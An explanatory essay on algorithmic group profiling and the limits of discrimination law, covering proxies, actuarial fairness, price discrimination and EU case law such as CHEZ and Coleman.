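# Algorithmic profiling by group: unfair treatment that discrimination law does not cover

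## How profiling sorts people into groups and what discrimination law covers

Algorithmic profiling means searching data about many people for statistical patterns and then using those patterns to decide how to treat one person who fits them. Banks do it with loan applicants, insurers with customers, employers with the people who apply for jobs, and advertisers with nearly everyone who goes online. Sorting people by group is much older than the computer: insurers set premiums by age and occupation long before they had one. What has changed is the supply of groups. With enough records, a shop might find that people who use a certain web browser pay less attention to prices, or an insurer that people whose house number includes a letter have more car accidents. (Some Dutch insurers did charge those households extra.)

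Discrimination law developed around a fairly short list of characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity, religion and disability. A person who pays more because of their browser or house number usually has no claim under discrimination law, however arbitrary the higher price may look, because these characteristics are rarely on the list and need not correlate with any that are. Scholars disagree about whether this is a gap or the proper limit of discrimination law. Some think that sorting people by reliable statistics is fair as long as it doesn't involve the listed characteristics. Others would lengthen the list, restrict what companies may infer about people, or ban particular uses of profiling. Lawyers often use the neutral word "differentiation" for treating people differently and reserve "discrimination" for the objectionable kind, because much of the dispute is about when unequal treatment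 is wrong.

### How a group profile comes about

A group profile is a statistical description of a set of people, used to decide how to treat anyone who fits it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) uses a fictional electricity company to show what can go wrong with such profiles. This section uses the same example to show how a profile is made.

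The company starts with five years of records on its customers: the car they drive, their postcode, their year of birth, and whether they left with an unpaid bill. It wants to predict the last item, which data scientists call the target variable. Somebody has to choose this variable, and the choice affects who gets a poor rating. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer who wants software to pick out good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from the office and depend on unreliable buses, the software will give them lower ratings, even where they do better work than their punctual colleagues.

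Next, software searches the records for features that correlate with the outcome. In the invented company's data, it finds a group of people who drive model X of brand Y, live in postcode ABCD and were born from 1981 to 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared owing the company an average of €1,000, while their neighbours outside the group left no debts. The software can find this pattern without anyone first suspecting that the car matters. A profile can also predict an outcome without describing its cause. Custers's encyclopedia entry *Data Mining and Profiling* gives the example of drivers of red cars getting lung cancer more often than drivers of blue ones.

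The simplest form the pattern can take is a rule. FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, from a European research network on identity, gives the example of an insurer that sends no brochure to anyone who lives in a certain postcode or earns less than €5,000 a year. The cutoff is strict, so someone who earns €4,999 gets no brochure. Clustering groups people whose data look alike, and an analyst then looks at what else the members share. A neural network spreads the pattern over many numerical weights, so there is no rule for anyone to read.

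Then a new customer applies. The company compares her car, address and birth year with the pattern, finds that she fits, and asks her for a deposit of €1,000, while everyone else pays €100. Charging the higher deposit is a separate choice, because the data give only a rate of unpaid bills. The company could instead have set a slightly higher tariff, installed a prepayment meter or done nothing.

### True of the group, false of the member

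The 5% describes a group, and it may not describe the woman who has just applied. The Dutch ethicist Anton Vedder raised this problem in *KDD* (knowledge discovery in databases). Vedder (1999) warned of a "deindividualization of the person", a tendency to judge people by the characteristics of a group instead of their own characteristics and merits. To analyze this problem, he distinguished between distributive and non-distributive profiles.

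He explains the distinction most clearly in a section he wrote for FIDIS. If every member of a group has a 30% chance of dying before the age of 30, the profile is distributive, because it is true of each person in the group. If 30% is instead the members' *average* chance, the profile is non-distributive. Some members may be in excellent health and others very ill, so the figure describes only the group as a whole.

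The electricity company's figure could be of either sort. In a group of a hundred people, each might have the same one-in-twenty chance of leaving without paying a debt, or five might be certain to do so and the other 95 certain not to. The old records would show five bad debts in a hundred either way. The company could tell the two cases apart only with more information about the individuals, such as how they paid their earlier bills. In the second case, the profile is accurate about the group as a whole but wrong about every member, since nobody in it has a 5% risk.

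Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough*, gives the example of Mary, who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. Data analysis shows that people who own both have a higher risk of a fatal disease. If the profile is non-distributive, Mary may be perfectly healthy and still count as high-risk. She may also stop counting as high-risk once she gives the dog away, even though her health has not changed.

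Vedder (1997), in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy*, looked at Dutch social health insurers that the government was partly privatising. They held medical and income data on about 60% of the population. Privacy law kept them from using the files of identifiable people for marketing, but they could turn those files into anonymous profiles of a postcode or a street. An insurer could then send attractive offers to "the residents of this street" where health prospects were good, or reject applicants from a postcode where they were poor, though as far as Vedder knew, no insurer had yet rejected anyone this way. Such an applicant would be rejected for a property that people like him, in Vedder's words, "do not even exhibit in reality". He would probably not know that the group existed. Its members have no ties to one another and did not choose to belong, so they would find it hard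 to complain together.

### Traits that a system guesses

Profiling systems can use recorded facts, such as a person's car, postcode and birth year. Many also use inferences, which are conclusions about a person that a system draws from other data, such as their likely income, risk or willingness to pay. Systems have long drawn inferences from search histories and shopping baskets, and they now also draw them from conversations with chatbots.

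Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's real age bracket, gender and country. They had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, remove the messages in which users described themselves and then guess the three traits from the rest. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true cases the model found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's messages was typically enough. Brazilians write in Portuguese, which raises the country score a little, but the gender score has no such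 easy explanation.

The model's mistakes are more informative than its scores. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model gave for its guesses and found the same few stereotypes repeated. It took technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of a young person. It identified only half of the 360 women correctly and classified 165 of them as men. It placed about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

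Personality seems harder to guess than gender. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and compared the models' guesses with questionnaires the speakers filled in during the same session. They concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited. They tested models of early 2025, and later ones may well do better.

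In Vedder's examples, the person belongs to the group, but the group's average may not describe her. Profiling can also go wrong when a system infers the wrong group. If a woman asks a chatbot about Linux and an advertising system therefore classifies her as a man, it treats her according to an average for men.

### What discrimination law protects

A protected ground is a characteristic on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. In the European Union, the main rules are in four directives, which member states must turn into national law. One, from 2000, prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in many areas of life, including the sale of goods and services. Another from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Two more cover sex discrimination, one from 2004 in goods and services and one from 2006 in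 employment. Protection therefore depends on both the ground and the setting. For example, an employer that rejects an applicant for being 40 must justify the decision under EU law, but an electricity company that refuses her as a customer for the same reason does not have to, unless national law goes further.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground. In an early British example from the 1980s, an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School wrote a program to sort applications, modelled on human selectors' past decisions. To reproduce those decisions, the program subtracted points for being female and for being non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated unlawfully. The EU directives allow few exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination, such as genuine occupational requirements, and for most grounds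 they list every exception.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Poor conditions for part-time staff are the textbook case, because in most workplaces more women than men work part-time. The employer need not have intended to discriminate, but can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. This defence is much wider than the one for direct discrimination. American lawyers call the corresponding doctrine disparate impact.

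Indirect discrimination law matters most for profiling because profiling can rely on proxies. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that can stand in for a protected ground because the two are correlated. A bank that has removed ethnicity from its data may still refuse loans to people in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. Deleting the postcode may not help either, because other columns often contain the same information, which computer scientists call "redundant encodings". Jernigan and Mistree, whose 2009 work Zuiderveen Borgesius describes, predicted which Facebook users were gay from the share of their friends who said they were gay. A company can choose a proxy on purpose to hide discrimination, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think companies probably discriminate by proxy more often by accident.

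Laws also differ in how they list protected grounds. A closed list, as in the EU directives, protects only the grounds it names. A semi-closed list names some grounds and allows for similar ones, as the European Convention on Human Rights does with the words "or other status". A fully open clause names no grounds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has such a clause, under which everyone is equal before the law. In theory, it covers unequal treatment by type of car as much as by ethnicity.

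### The deposit when the group tracks ethnicity

In the first version of the electricity company example, 90% of the people with that car, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. Among their neighbours outside the group, who pay the €100 deposit, 95% are white. The company doesn't know this, because it does not record skin colour and has only looked for patterns in its unpaid bills. But a dark-skinned applicant in that neighbourhood is very likely to face a €1,000 deposit, while a white applicant almost never faces one.

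Discrimination law applies here, at least on paper. The three features together are a proxy for ethnicity, and the deposit rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, so the company has to justify it. The company's expected loss on a customer in the group is 5% of €1,000, or €50, and the deposit is twenty times that. The company would reply that a deposit is security rather than a price, so it has to match the debt that might occur, and the customer gets it back. A court would then have to weigh a full guarantee for the company against the burden on the 95% of customers in the group who would have paid anyway, and ask whether a smaller deposit or a check of payment history would have worked nearly as well. The outcome is uncertain, but the applicant at least has a legal argument if she discovers the pattern.

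### Three kinds of group

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, divides the groups that automated systems use into three kinds. The first is legally protected groups and their proxies, such as the electricity customers just described. The second is groups that anyone can understand but that the law does not protect, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers, sad teenagers, single parents and poor people. The third is groups that no human can describe. Sometimes this is because the features mean nothing to us, as with single pixels in a picture or the movements of a mouse across a web page. In other cases we understand the features but not how they separate the groups. For example, software might cluster people by how often they use certain words in their posts, but no one could say in ordinary language what puts a person in one cluster rather than another.

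Wachter calls the unprotected and the indescribable groups together "algorithmic groups", and assumes that they do not correlate with any protected ground. If they do, they are proxies and existing law can cover them. The assumption may not hold for all her examples. Most single parents are women, so a lender who marks down single parents may be discriminating indirectly by sex. A group's name is not enough to tell whether it is a proxy, so someone has to measure who is in it.

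Disadvantage is hard to measure when an algorithm creates the groups. A claimant has to connect a neutral-looking rule to a protected ground and to a significant disadvantage for people who share it, so she must know roughly who belongs to the group. If the group is a cluster that exists for a few weeks inside an advertising system, she usually won't know even that she is in it. Companies have little reason to investigate these groups, because their software works equally well whether or not anyone understands them. Wachter adds that a system can split people into groups so mixed that a disadvantage for women, for example, no longer shows up in any of them. Her remedy, one of the main proposals for extending the law, is to treat categories that people cannot know or influence as if they were inborn traits.

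### The deposit when the group tracks nothing protected

In their second version, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius keep the car, the postcode, the birth years, the 5% and the €1,000, but the group now has the same ethnic make-up and share of women as the whole country. Fitting the profile therefore gives no clue to a person's ethnicity or sex. They admit that this is far-fetched and offer it only for the sake of analysis. They also give the group the same age mix as the country, which is impossible for people born within seven years of each other. This error doesn't affect the example, because the EU directive that protects age applies only to work. The customer who has to pay €1,000 therefore has no claim under the directives. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give three reasons why she might still have been treated unfairly.

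Such a deposit can deepen economic inequality. Suppose that most people in the group are poor and most people outside it are comfortably off. Then those with the least money have to put down ten times as much for the same electricity. Although the deposit is eventually returned, a household that has to borrow €1,000 at 10% pays €100 a year in interest, twice the company's expected loss on the contract. A household with savings can hand over the same amount for a few years and hardly notice. If a bank uses the same profile to set interest rates, the loan costs more too, and each profile worsens the effect of the other.

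The criteria may also seem irrelevant. Most people would accept that a lender looks at their salary and credit record. Paying more because of the make of one's car feels like being punished for nothing, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare it to the Dutch house numbers. They specify that the criteria are irrelevant from the customer's point of view. The car may predict unpaid bills quite well, perhaps because people buy that make when money is short, and a customer who heard that explanation might object less, or object to something else. The complaint is therefore partly about not being given a reason, and it is stronger when the company itself doesn't know why the pattern holds than when a good reason exists.

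Profiling can also lead a company to misjudge individuals. Alice fits the profile and still has to pay the €1,000 deposit, although she has never missed a payment. Strictly speaking, the model has made no false prediction about her, because a 5% chance of default is compatible with her paying every bill. But she can object that the company treats her as a bad risk because of what a few strangers did. Of every hundred people who pay the deposit, 95 will not default either, however accurate the 5% estimate is.

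Not everyone affected can make all of these complaints. If Alice is wealthy, she could complain that the company has misjudged her, but hardly that it is making her poor. A customer who will not pay his debt can't complain that the prediction was wrong, but he can still ask why his car should matter. A remedy for one complaint may therefore leave the others unresolved. For example, better data on individual payment histories would help Alice but not a poor household with a patchy record. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that whether a case of this kind is unfair depends on the circumstances. They aim only to show that differentiation can be unfair, or at least controversial, when no protected group is worse off.

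They also warn against drawing too sharp a line between their two versions. In many countries income correlates with skin colour, so a practice that makes the poor pay more will often make ethnic minorities pay more too, and the economic complaint becomes one that discrimination law recognises. Wrong predictions also overlap with protected grounds. They quote the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who points out that there is always proportionately less data about a minority, so models tend to fit its members worse, and a pattern that holds for the majority may not hold for them at all. Alice is therefore more likely to belong to a minority than chance would suggest.

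The two versions look the same to the company. The features, debts and deposits are identical, and the company's files don't show the group's ethnic make-up, the one fact that separates the unlawful practice from the lawful one. This is partly because European data protection law bans the use of data on ethnic origin in principle, with some exceptions. A company that wanted to check which version applied to it would therefore often lack the data.

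## The case that sorting people by group statistics is usually fair

Most defenders of profiling admit that it misjudges some individuals, such as Alice, the reliable customer who has to pay a €1,000 deposit for her electricity. But they argue that any other way of deciding would misjudge people too, and often more of them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this case at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Economists and defenders of free contract have added arguments about what prices are for and how far discrimination law should reach.

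### Every decision generalises

As Stein (2004) explains in *Generalizing Disability*, Schauer sets aside spurious generalisations, which have no statistical support, and defends those that are true of a group more often than of people (or dogs) in general. Bulldogs, for example, tend to have worse hips than most other dogs, although many have good hips.

In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft of one of the book's chapters, Schauer starts with a real lawsuit. One night in 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but she could show that only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. In a civil case, she needed only to show that her claim was more likely true than not. The judge still refused to let a jury hear the case because she had only probabilities and no "direct" evidence, and the state's highest court agreed.

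Schauer thinks the same court would have let the jury decide if Smith had claimed to glimpse the company's name through fog, without her glasses, on a bus that was driving away. That glimpse might well be less reliable evidence than the licence. It also depends on a generalisation, that things that looked like this to Smith in the past were usually what she thought they were. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound is plainly reasoning from past sounds, and Schauer argues that sight works the same way.

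People who ignore group figures can also misread individual evidence. In an example Schauer takes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 of a town's 100 taxis are green and 15 are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. She would call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. Of those 29 taxis, 17 are green, so the taxi in the accident was probably green (59%).

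If Schauer is right, checking Alice's payment history would still mean judging her by group statistics. She would just be in a smaller group, people who have paid every bill for five years, most of whom will pay the next one. Liu and Liang (2020) quote him as saying that an apparently individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". This is a serious problem for any claimed right to be treated as an individual, if that means a right to be judged without generalisations.

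Schauer adds that formulas often beat personal judgement, for example in predicting which offenders will commit another crime, and that they are cheaper and apply the same rule to everyone. Herrington (2004), in *Can Stereotyping, and Profiling, Ever Be Good Things?*, stresses that writing down the rules of thumb customs officers had long relied on lets other people check whether each one belongs in the profile. This is much harder to do with a pricing model that a company keeps secret, or a neural network that nobody can read, than with a customs checklist.

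The complaint that a criterion seems irrelevant also looks weaker on this view, because a criterion can predict well even when no one can explain why. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the example of irregular eye movements, which predict schizophrenia very well although they are neither a cause nor a symptom of it.

### Testing the argument on the driving age

Hardly anyone objects when a country lets nobody drive before the age of 17, even though some 15-year-olds would drive safely and some 40-year-olds do not. This is because testing every child who wanted a licence would be expensive, and the test would miss a good deal. An examiner has to generalise from 40 minutes of driving to years of it, and cannot see how a teenager will drive at night with three friends in the car. Age helps predict some of what the test misses, so it makes sense to use both.

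But people accept the minimum driving age partly for reasons other than its accuracy. Everyone is 15 once, so the rule burdens everyone about equally, and it stops applying on a birthday they know in advance. Legislators adopted it in public and can change it. None of this is true for the electricity customer with the wrong car and postcode. She may stay in the group for years without knowing that it exists, while her neighbours never belong to it. The driving age therefore shows that generalising isn't wrong in itself, but it is weaker evidence that every accurate generalisation is fair.

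Upper age limits are harder to defend. When US airline pilots had to retire at 60, researchers tested 118 noncommercial pilots aged 40 to 69 in a flight simulator over three years. Scientific American's *Gray Skies* reported their finding that experience can offset the effects of ageing. Schauer could rightly reply that flying hours are also a group statistic. But his argument would then support the best generalisation available at a reasonable cost, which may not be the one a company uses.

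### Accuracy and the cost of errors

Even the best available generalisation does not settle who should pay for its mistakes. Suppose the electricity company has 10,000 customers, 100 of whom fit the bad profile. Five of those 100 will leave owing €1,000 each, a total of €5,000 over five years. The company can ask all 100 for a large deposit, or it can charge every customer an extra 50 cents in total over the same five years. The 5% estimate is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy gives the company no reason to prefer either option.

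Schauer himself reasons this way about airports in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004). He says that the alternative to ethnic profiling is usually not thousands of deaths but "arriving 30 minutes earlier at the airport". All passengers can accept a small inconvenience so that a few do not bear a large burden. It is hard to see why this reasoning should apply only to ethnicity. People profiled by the car they drive are less insulted, and they may have a weaker claim to relief, but a small burden on everyone could still spare them a large one.

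Schauer also observes that many decisions are all or nothing. A parent either hires a babysitter or doesn't, and a court that thinks a company is 80% likely to be liable doesn't award 80% of the damages. But a company that sets prices could charge each customer in the group an extra €50, the expected loss, instead of asking for €1,000. Alice would still pay for other people's debts, but far less. Schauer's argument therefore supports a modest surcharge better than a large deposit or a refusal.

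### Actuarial fairness and adverse selection

"Decision-making by generalization is the stock in trade of the insurance industry," Schauer told the magazine. When he buys a sports car, he pays for the risks that other sports-car owners take, even though he says he could prove he doesn't drive like them. Insurers call the principle actuarial fairness, which means that each insured person should pay a premium equal to the expected cost of their risk. In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) write this premium as E[Y|X = x], the average loss Y among people whose recorded features X have the values x.

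Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 5% chance of losing €10,000 this year and the other half have a 1% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the fair premiums are €500 and €100. If the insurer charges everyone the same, it needs €300 from each, so a low-risk customer pays three times her expected loss. She might be willing to pay somewhat more than €100 to avoid the chance of a ruinous bill, but perhaps not €300.

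If 25 of the 50 low-risk customers leave, the other 75 have expected claims of €27,500, so the premium has to rise to about €367. More low-risk customers then leave, and when only the high-risk ones are left, the premium is €500. Economists call this adverse selection. The single price ends up helping nobody, because the high-risk customers pay what they would have paid under separate prices, and the low-risk customers either have no insurance or have gone to a rival that can tell they are low-risk. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, thinks New York's limits on health insurance pricing started such a process, and the Independent Institute's summary of his work mentions a plan whose customers' median age rose by 3.5 years within a year.

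The argument is sound, but it justifies only rough classes, as Pantin (2025) says in *Premium Justice* even though he defends risk-based prices. Suppose two groups had risks of 1.2% and 1%, with fair premiums of €120 and €100. At a single price of €110, a low-risk customer willing to pay up to €125 would stay. In motor insurance data from Charpentier and his colleagues, 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women make a claim in a year, so a simple adjustment to make prices gender-neutral raises women's premiums by 5.8% and lowers men's by 3%. Few women are likely to give up car insurance over that. Pantin adds that people often misjudge their own risk or renew their policies out of habit, and that collapsing markets are surprisingly hard to find in practice.

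The argument from adverse selection is even weaker for algorithmic groups. Customers who don't know they are low-risk can't leave a pool for that reason, and a customer may have no idea that her house number predicts accidents. A rival insurer could use the house number to offer her a lower price, unless the law stops all insurers from using it. The fear of adverse selection is therefore a good reason for one insurer not to give up a predictor alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that applies to all insurers.

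Pantin defends risk-based premiums by appealing to equality. Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical costs of $5,000 this year, while David expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected costs for insurance, so $6,250 for Charles and $4,375 for David. At a single price of $4,250, Charles gets a benefit of $2,000 and David only $125. If each pays his expected costs, the benefits are $1,250 and $875. The total benefit is $2,125 either way. Pantin argues that neither man has a better claim to this total, because insurance only works when people pool their risks, so the more equal division is fairer.

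This argument is clever, but it covers only what the two men gain from the policy. Charles starts the year $1,500 worse off because of his genes, and the risk-based price doesn't change that. Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles compensation and thinks the government should normally pay it from taxes. Pantin's position is attractive when the government does pay, but otherwise Charles bears the cost.

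Pooling may also have value beyond its benefit to either man. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, contrasts "mutual" insurance, in which people pay according to their risk, with "solidaristic" insurance, which ignores differences in risk. She worries that insurers will move from solidaristic to mutual insurance just because better data make it possible, without anyone asking which is right for a given risk. The data also don't always show what a person chose. A customer in a poor neighbourhood with no decent food shop may look, from her card payments, like someone who prefers junk food.

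More accurate prediction also reduces the protection that insurance provides. Of every 100 people with a 5% risk of losing €10,000 this year, about five will lose it. An insurer that could identify those five would charge them €10,000 each and the other 95 nothing. Both premiums would be actuarially fair, and nobody would be insured against the loss. Insurers are nowhere near this accurate, but the example shows that charging all 100 people €500 is actuarially fair only given what the insurer knows. Actuarial fairness doesn't determine how much the insurer should know.

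### Prices fitted to willingness to pay

A sports-car owner's premium at least reflects the expected cost of insuring him. But a shop can charge different prices to customers who cost the same to serve, by estimating the most each would pay. Economists call this price discrimination, and critics call it surveillance pricing when a company uses personal data to do it.

The economic case for sorting buyers by group is that poorer buyers may get a lower price. Suppose that 100 wealthier people would pay up to €100 for a piece of software and 100 poorer people up to €40, and that extra copies cost nothing to make. A company that has to charge everyone the same price will choose €100 and take in €10,000, because €40 would bring in only €8,000. The poorer people then won't buy the software. If the company can tell the groups apart, it can keep charging the wealthier group €100 and charge the poorer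 group €35. The poorer people can now buy the software, the wealthier pay no more than before, and the company earns an extra €3,500. Student discounts can work this way.

The result depends on the numbers, however. With only 50 wealthier customers, the best single price is €40, which brings in €6,000, compared with €5,000 at €100, and everybody buys. Separate prices would then raise the price for wealthier customers to €100 without helping the poorer ones. A seller who knew the most each person would pay would charge exactly that, and as Pantin notes, all customers would equally gain nothing from buying. Competition normally prevents this, because a rival can undercut the higher prices. Sellers are therefore best able to tailor prices to individuals when their customers have few alternatives.

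Poorer buyers may not gain from such pricing, because a high willingness to pay isn't always a sign of wealth. A pensioner without a car may accept a high price at the only shop she can reach, while her well-paid neighbour compares five shops online and waits for a sale. If users of a certain browser check prices less carefully, a shop that charges them more is charging for inattention. A shop that sets prices to maximise profit has no reason to distinguish wealth from need or haste, so it takes evidence to show whether poorer people gain. In *San Francisco*, a piece for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia and Tsukayama (2026) object to surveillance pricing as part of a business model that depends on invading people's privacy. This objection would stand even if the poor paid less.

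### Freedom of contract and historical subordination

Some defenders of profiling argue from freedom of contract rather than from statistics. They hold that people may deal with whom they like, on terms both sides accept. Epstein argues that a contract should leave everyone who signs it better off, and that insurers can't survive if they must accept people whose large bills are already certain. He would rather the government subsidise such people openly than make insurers cover them, so that voters can see and debate the cost. But he doubts that politicians would do this well, and would prefer charity.

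If free dealing is the rule, discrimination law is an exception that needs a special reason. The usual reason is that employers, landlords and shops have shut out women and ethnic minorities so widely and for so long that one more refusal adds to a disadvantage they meet in many parts of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view held by the legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan, who thinks the law's overall purpose is to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups without unduly burdening those who must obey it. Dog owners have no such history of exclusion, and one who pays more for home insurance can still expect normal treatment from her employer and her bank. If every group could sue, companies would also have to be ready to defend almost any price in court.

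This is a good reason to treat ethnicity differently from dog ownership, but a less convincing one for leaving everyone else unprotected. Hinsch argues that a history of exclusion makes discrimination more harmful but isn't what makes it wrong. On his account, a practice wrongs people when it regularly puts burdens on them that its benefits cannot justify, counting their interests at least equally with other people's. They need not have suffered before, or even know that they share the feature in question. His test is hard to apply because, as he accepts, reasonable people will weigh the burdens differently. He concludes that legislatures rather than courts should set most of the rules, which partly answers the worry about endless lawsuits.

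Dog owners are also the easiest example for this side. Wachter's unprotected groups include poor people and single parents, and it would be odd to deny that people have looked down on them or shut them out. An argument from history would have to examine each group's history, and might well support protecting more groups.

The argument from freedom of contract is weakest where customers cannot refuse to buy. Avraham (2021) points out that private insurers need a licence from the state, and that states often require people to buy insurance. He argues that the state can fairly impose rules against discrimination in return for protecting insurers from competition and guaranteeing demand. Much the same argument could apply to electricity, which a household can hardly refuse to buy, but it is harder to apply to an online shoe shop.

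American insurance law doesn't follow the argument from history either. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, collected the rules of all 51 US jurisdictions and found that they varied widely and rarely banned the use of suspect traits outright. *Ensuring an Underclass*, an article on stigma in insurance, objects that, as a result, unequal treatment that would be illegal in employment counts as fair in insurance if the statistics support it. Anyone who thinks the law should concentrate on historically subordinated groups has reason to want stricter insurance rules, even if those rules wouldn't help dog owners.

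### What defenders of profiling concede

Schauer rejects some generalisations even when the statistics support them. He opposes excluding women from jobs on the basis of average differences between the sexes, because he thinks people have too often used such averages to excuse decisions they had already made. He also thinks officials give race too much weight because it is so easy to see. A paroled explosives expert who pays cash for a one-way airline ticket is far more alarming than a young man from the Middle East, but the facts that make him alarming are harder to see.

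Pantin would allow a single price for everyone in some kinds of insurance. He thinks the case for this is strongest for basic health cover where the government won't pay for it directly, and for severe genetic diseases such as Huntington's. He also accepts that a classification, even if it is accurate, can be wrong because it demeans people. *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* takes a similar middle position. It rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust, but finds that the two main arguments for classifying people by risk prove too much.

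Schauer's first concession, that a generalisation must have real statistical support, is the most important one for algorithmic groups. He believes the New Jersey police who stopped Black drivers to search for drugs failed this test, and he calls what they did harassment. Critics could examine that practice because drivers knew who was being stopped. A customer who pays more because she belongs to an unnamed cluster doesn't know who else is in it, and she usually has to take the company's word that the pattern is real.

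## The case for relying on protected grounds, through proxies and open lists

Many discrimination lawyers think some profiling is unfair but see no need for a new theory of whom the law should protect. Some expect the existing grounds to cover most of the harm, because harmful profiles will often hurt one sex or ethnic group more than others. Others would add grounds to the list, or let courts add them, to cover profiles that don't correlate with any existing ground.

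### Proxies that a model finds by itself

The American law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz explain in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) why the existing grounds might cover much of this unfair treatment. They define proxy discrimination more narrowly than most writers do, as the use of a neutral-looking feature that is useful to a company at least partly because it correlates with a protected characteristic. The company doesn't have to know why the feature is useful. Suppose the law forbids an insurer to use genetic tests, but its software predicts expensive claims from membership in an online support group for people with a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The software is then in effect using the gene variant to predict claims.

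Postcodes can work the same way. Suppose 10% of people with some protected trait make a claim each year and 5% of other people do, wherever they live. In Northside 80% of residents have the trait, and in Southside 20% do. Each year, 9% of Northside residents and 6% of Southside residents will then make a claim. An insurer that deletes the trait from its records but keeps the postcode will charge Northside residents 50% more than Southside residents. If the model included the trait, the postcode would add nothing to the prediction.

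This suggests one of the remedies Prince and Schwarcz discuss. The insurer first fits its model with the trait included, so that the postcode's weight reflects only what the postcode predicts by itself. It then ignores the trait when it sets prices, and everyone in the example pays for a risk of 7.5%. But the insurer has to know who has the trait, and European companies are often not allowed to record this.

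Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem to grow as companies collect more data, because software that isn't given a predictive trait will find closer substitutes for it. Banks, Charles and colleagues note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) that even where people shop and bank can predict default, partly because of segregation and unequal inherited wealth. The resulting racial gap can arise without intent, as seems to have happened when the Dutch student-grant checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background.

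The argument gives a good reason to expect proxies wherever a protected trait predicts something a company cares about, but not where the trait predicts nothing. Banks and colleagues themselves think some machine-made groups will recreate race and others will "resemble race without tracking it".

### When a close proxy counts as direct discrimination

Lawyers usually treat the use of a proxy as indirect discrimination, which a company may justify. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers do this too quickly, and that some biased software discriminates directly under British and EU law. In those cases the company has almost no defence, however accurate the software is.

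Their argument builds on an English case about a swimming pool. Eastleigh council let people over the state pension age swim free. At the time women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming, only he had to pay. The House of Lords held in 1990 that the council had directly discriminated against him by sex. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but its criterion itself depended on sex. Software can pick up such a criterion without anyone choosing it. An experimental recruiting tool at Amazon, later abandoned, marked down CVs that named certain all-women's colleges, and practically everyone who lost points that way was a woman.

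Adams-Prassl and his co-authors also think that prejudice can pass from people into a model. If managers rated women lower because they were women, and software learns to copy the ratings, the company is still treating women worse because of their sex.

This argument is persuasive when a proxy closely matches a protected ground, but a profile built from many loosely correlated features will rarely match one so exactly. In the electricity company example, 90% of the people who face the €1,000 deposit have dark skin. Because the match is inexact, the deposit would probably remain indirect discrimination, which the company could still try to justify.

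Courts can also move a case from direct to indirect discrimination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how the Dutch Equal Treatment Commission dealt with a rule that barred sexually active gay men from giving blood. Dutch law had no public health exemption for direct discrimination by sexual orientation. The commission decided that the discrimination was indirect because the rule concerned sexual behaviour, and it could then accept the public health argument. The company's defence therefore depends on a distinction that courts can shift when they dislike the result.

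### People whom a profile groups with others

A profile can harm people who lack the protected trait. In most of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ fixed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mainly Roma district it put them six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, and said it wanted to stop tampering. Anelia Nikolova had a shop in the district but was not Roma. The EU Court of Justice held in 2015 that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

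The Court had taken a similar step in 2008 in the case of Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary who said her employer treated her worse because she cared for a disabled son. She was not disabled, but the Court held that EU law prohibits direct discrimination against someone because of another person's disability. Lawyers call this discrimination by association.

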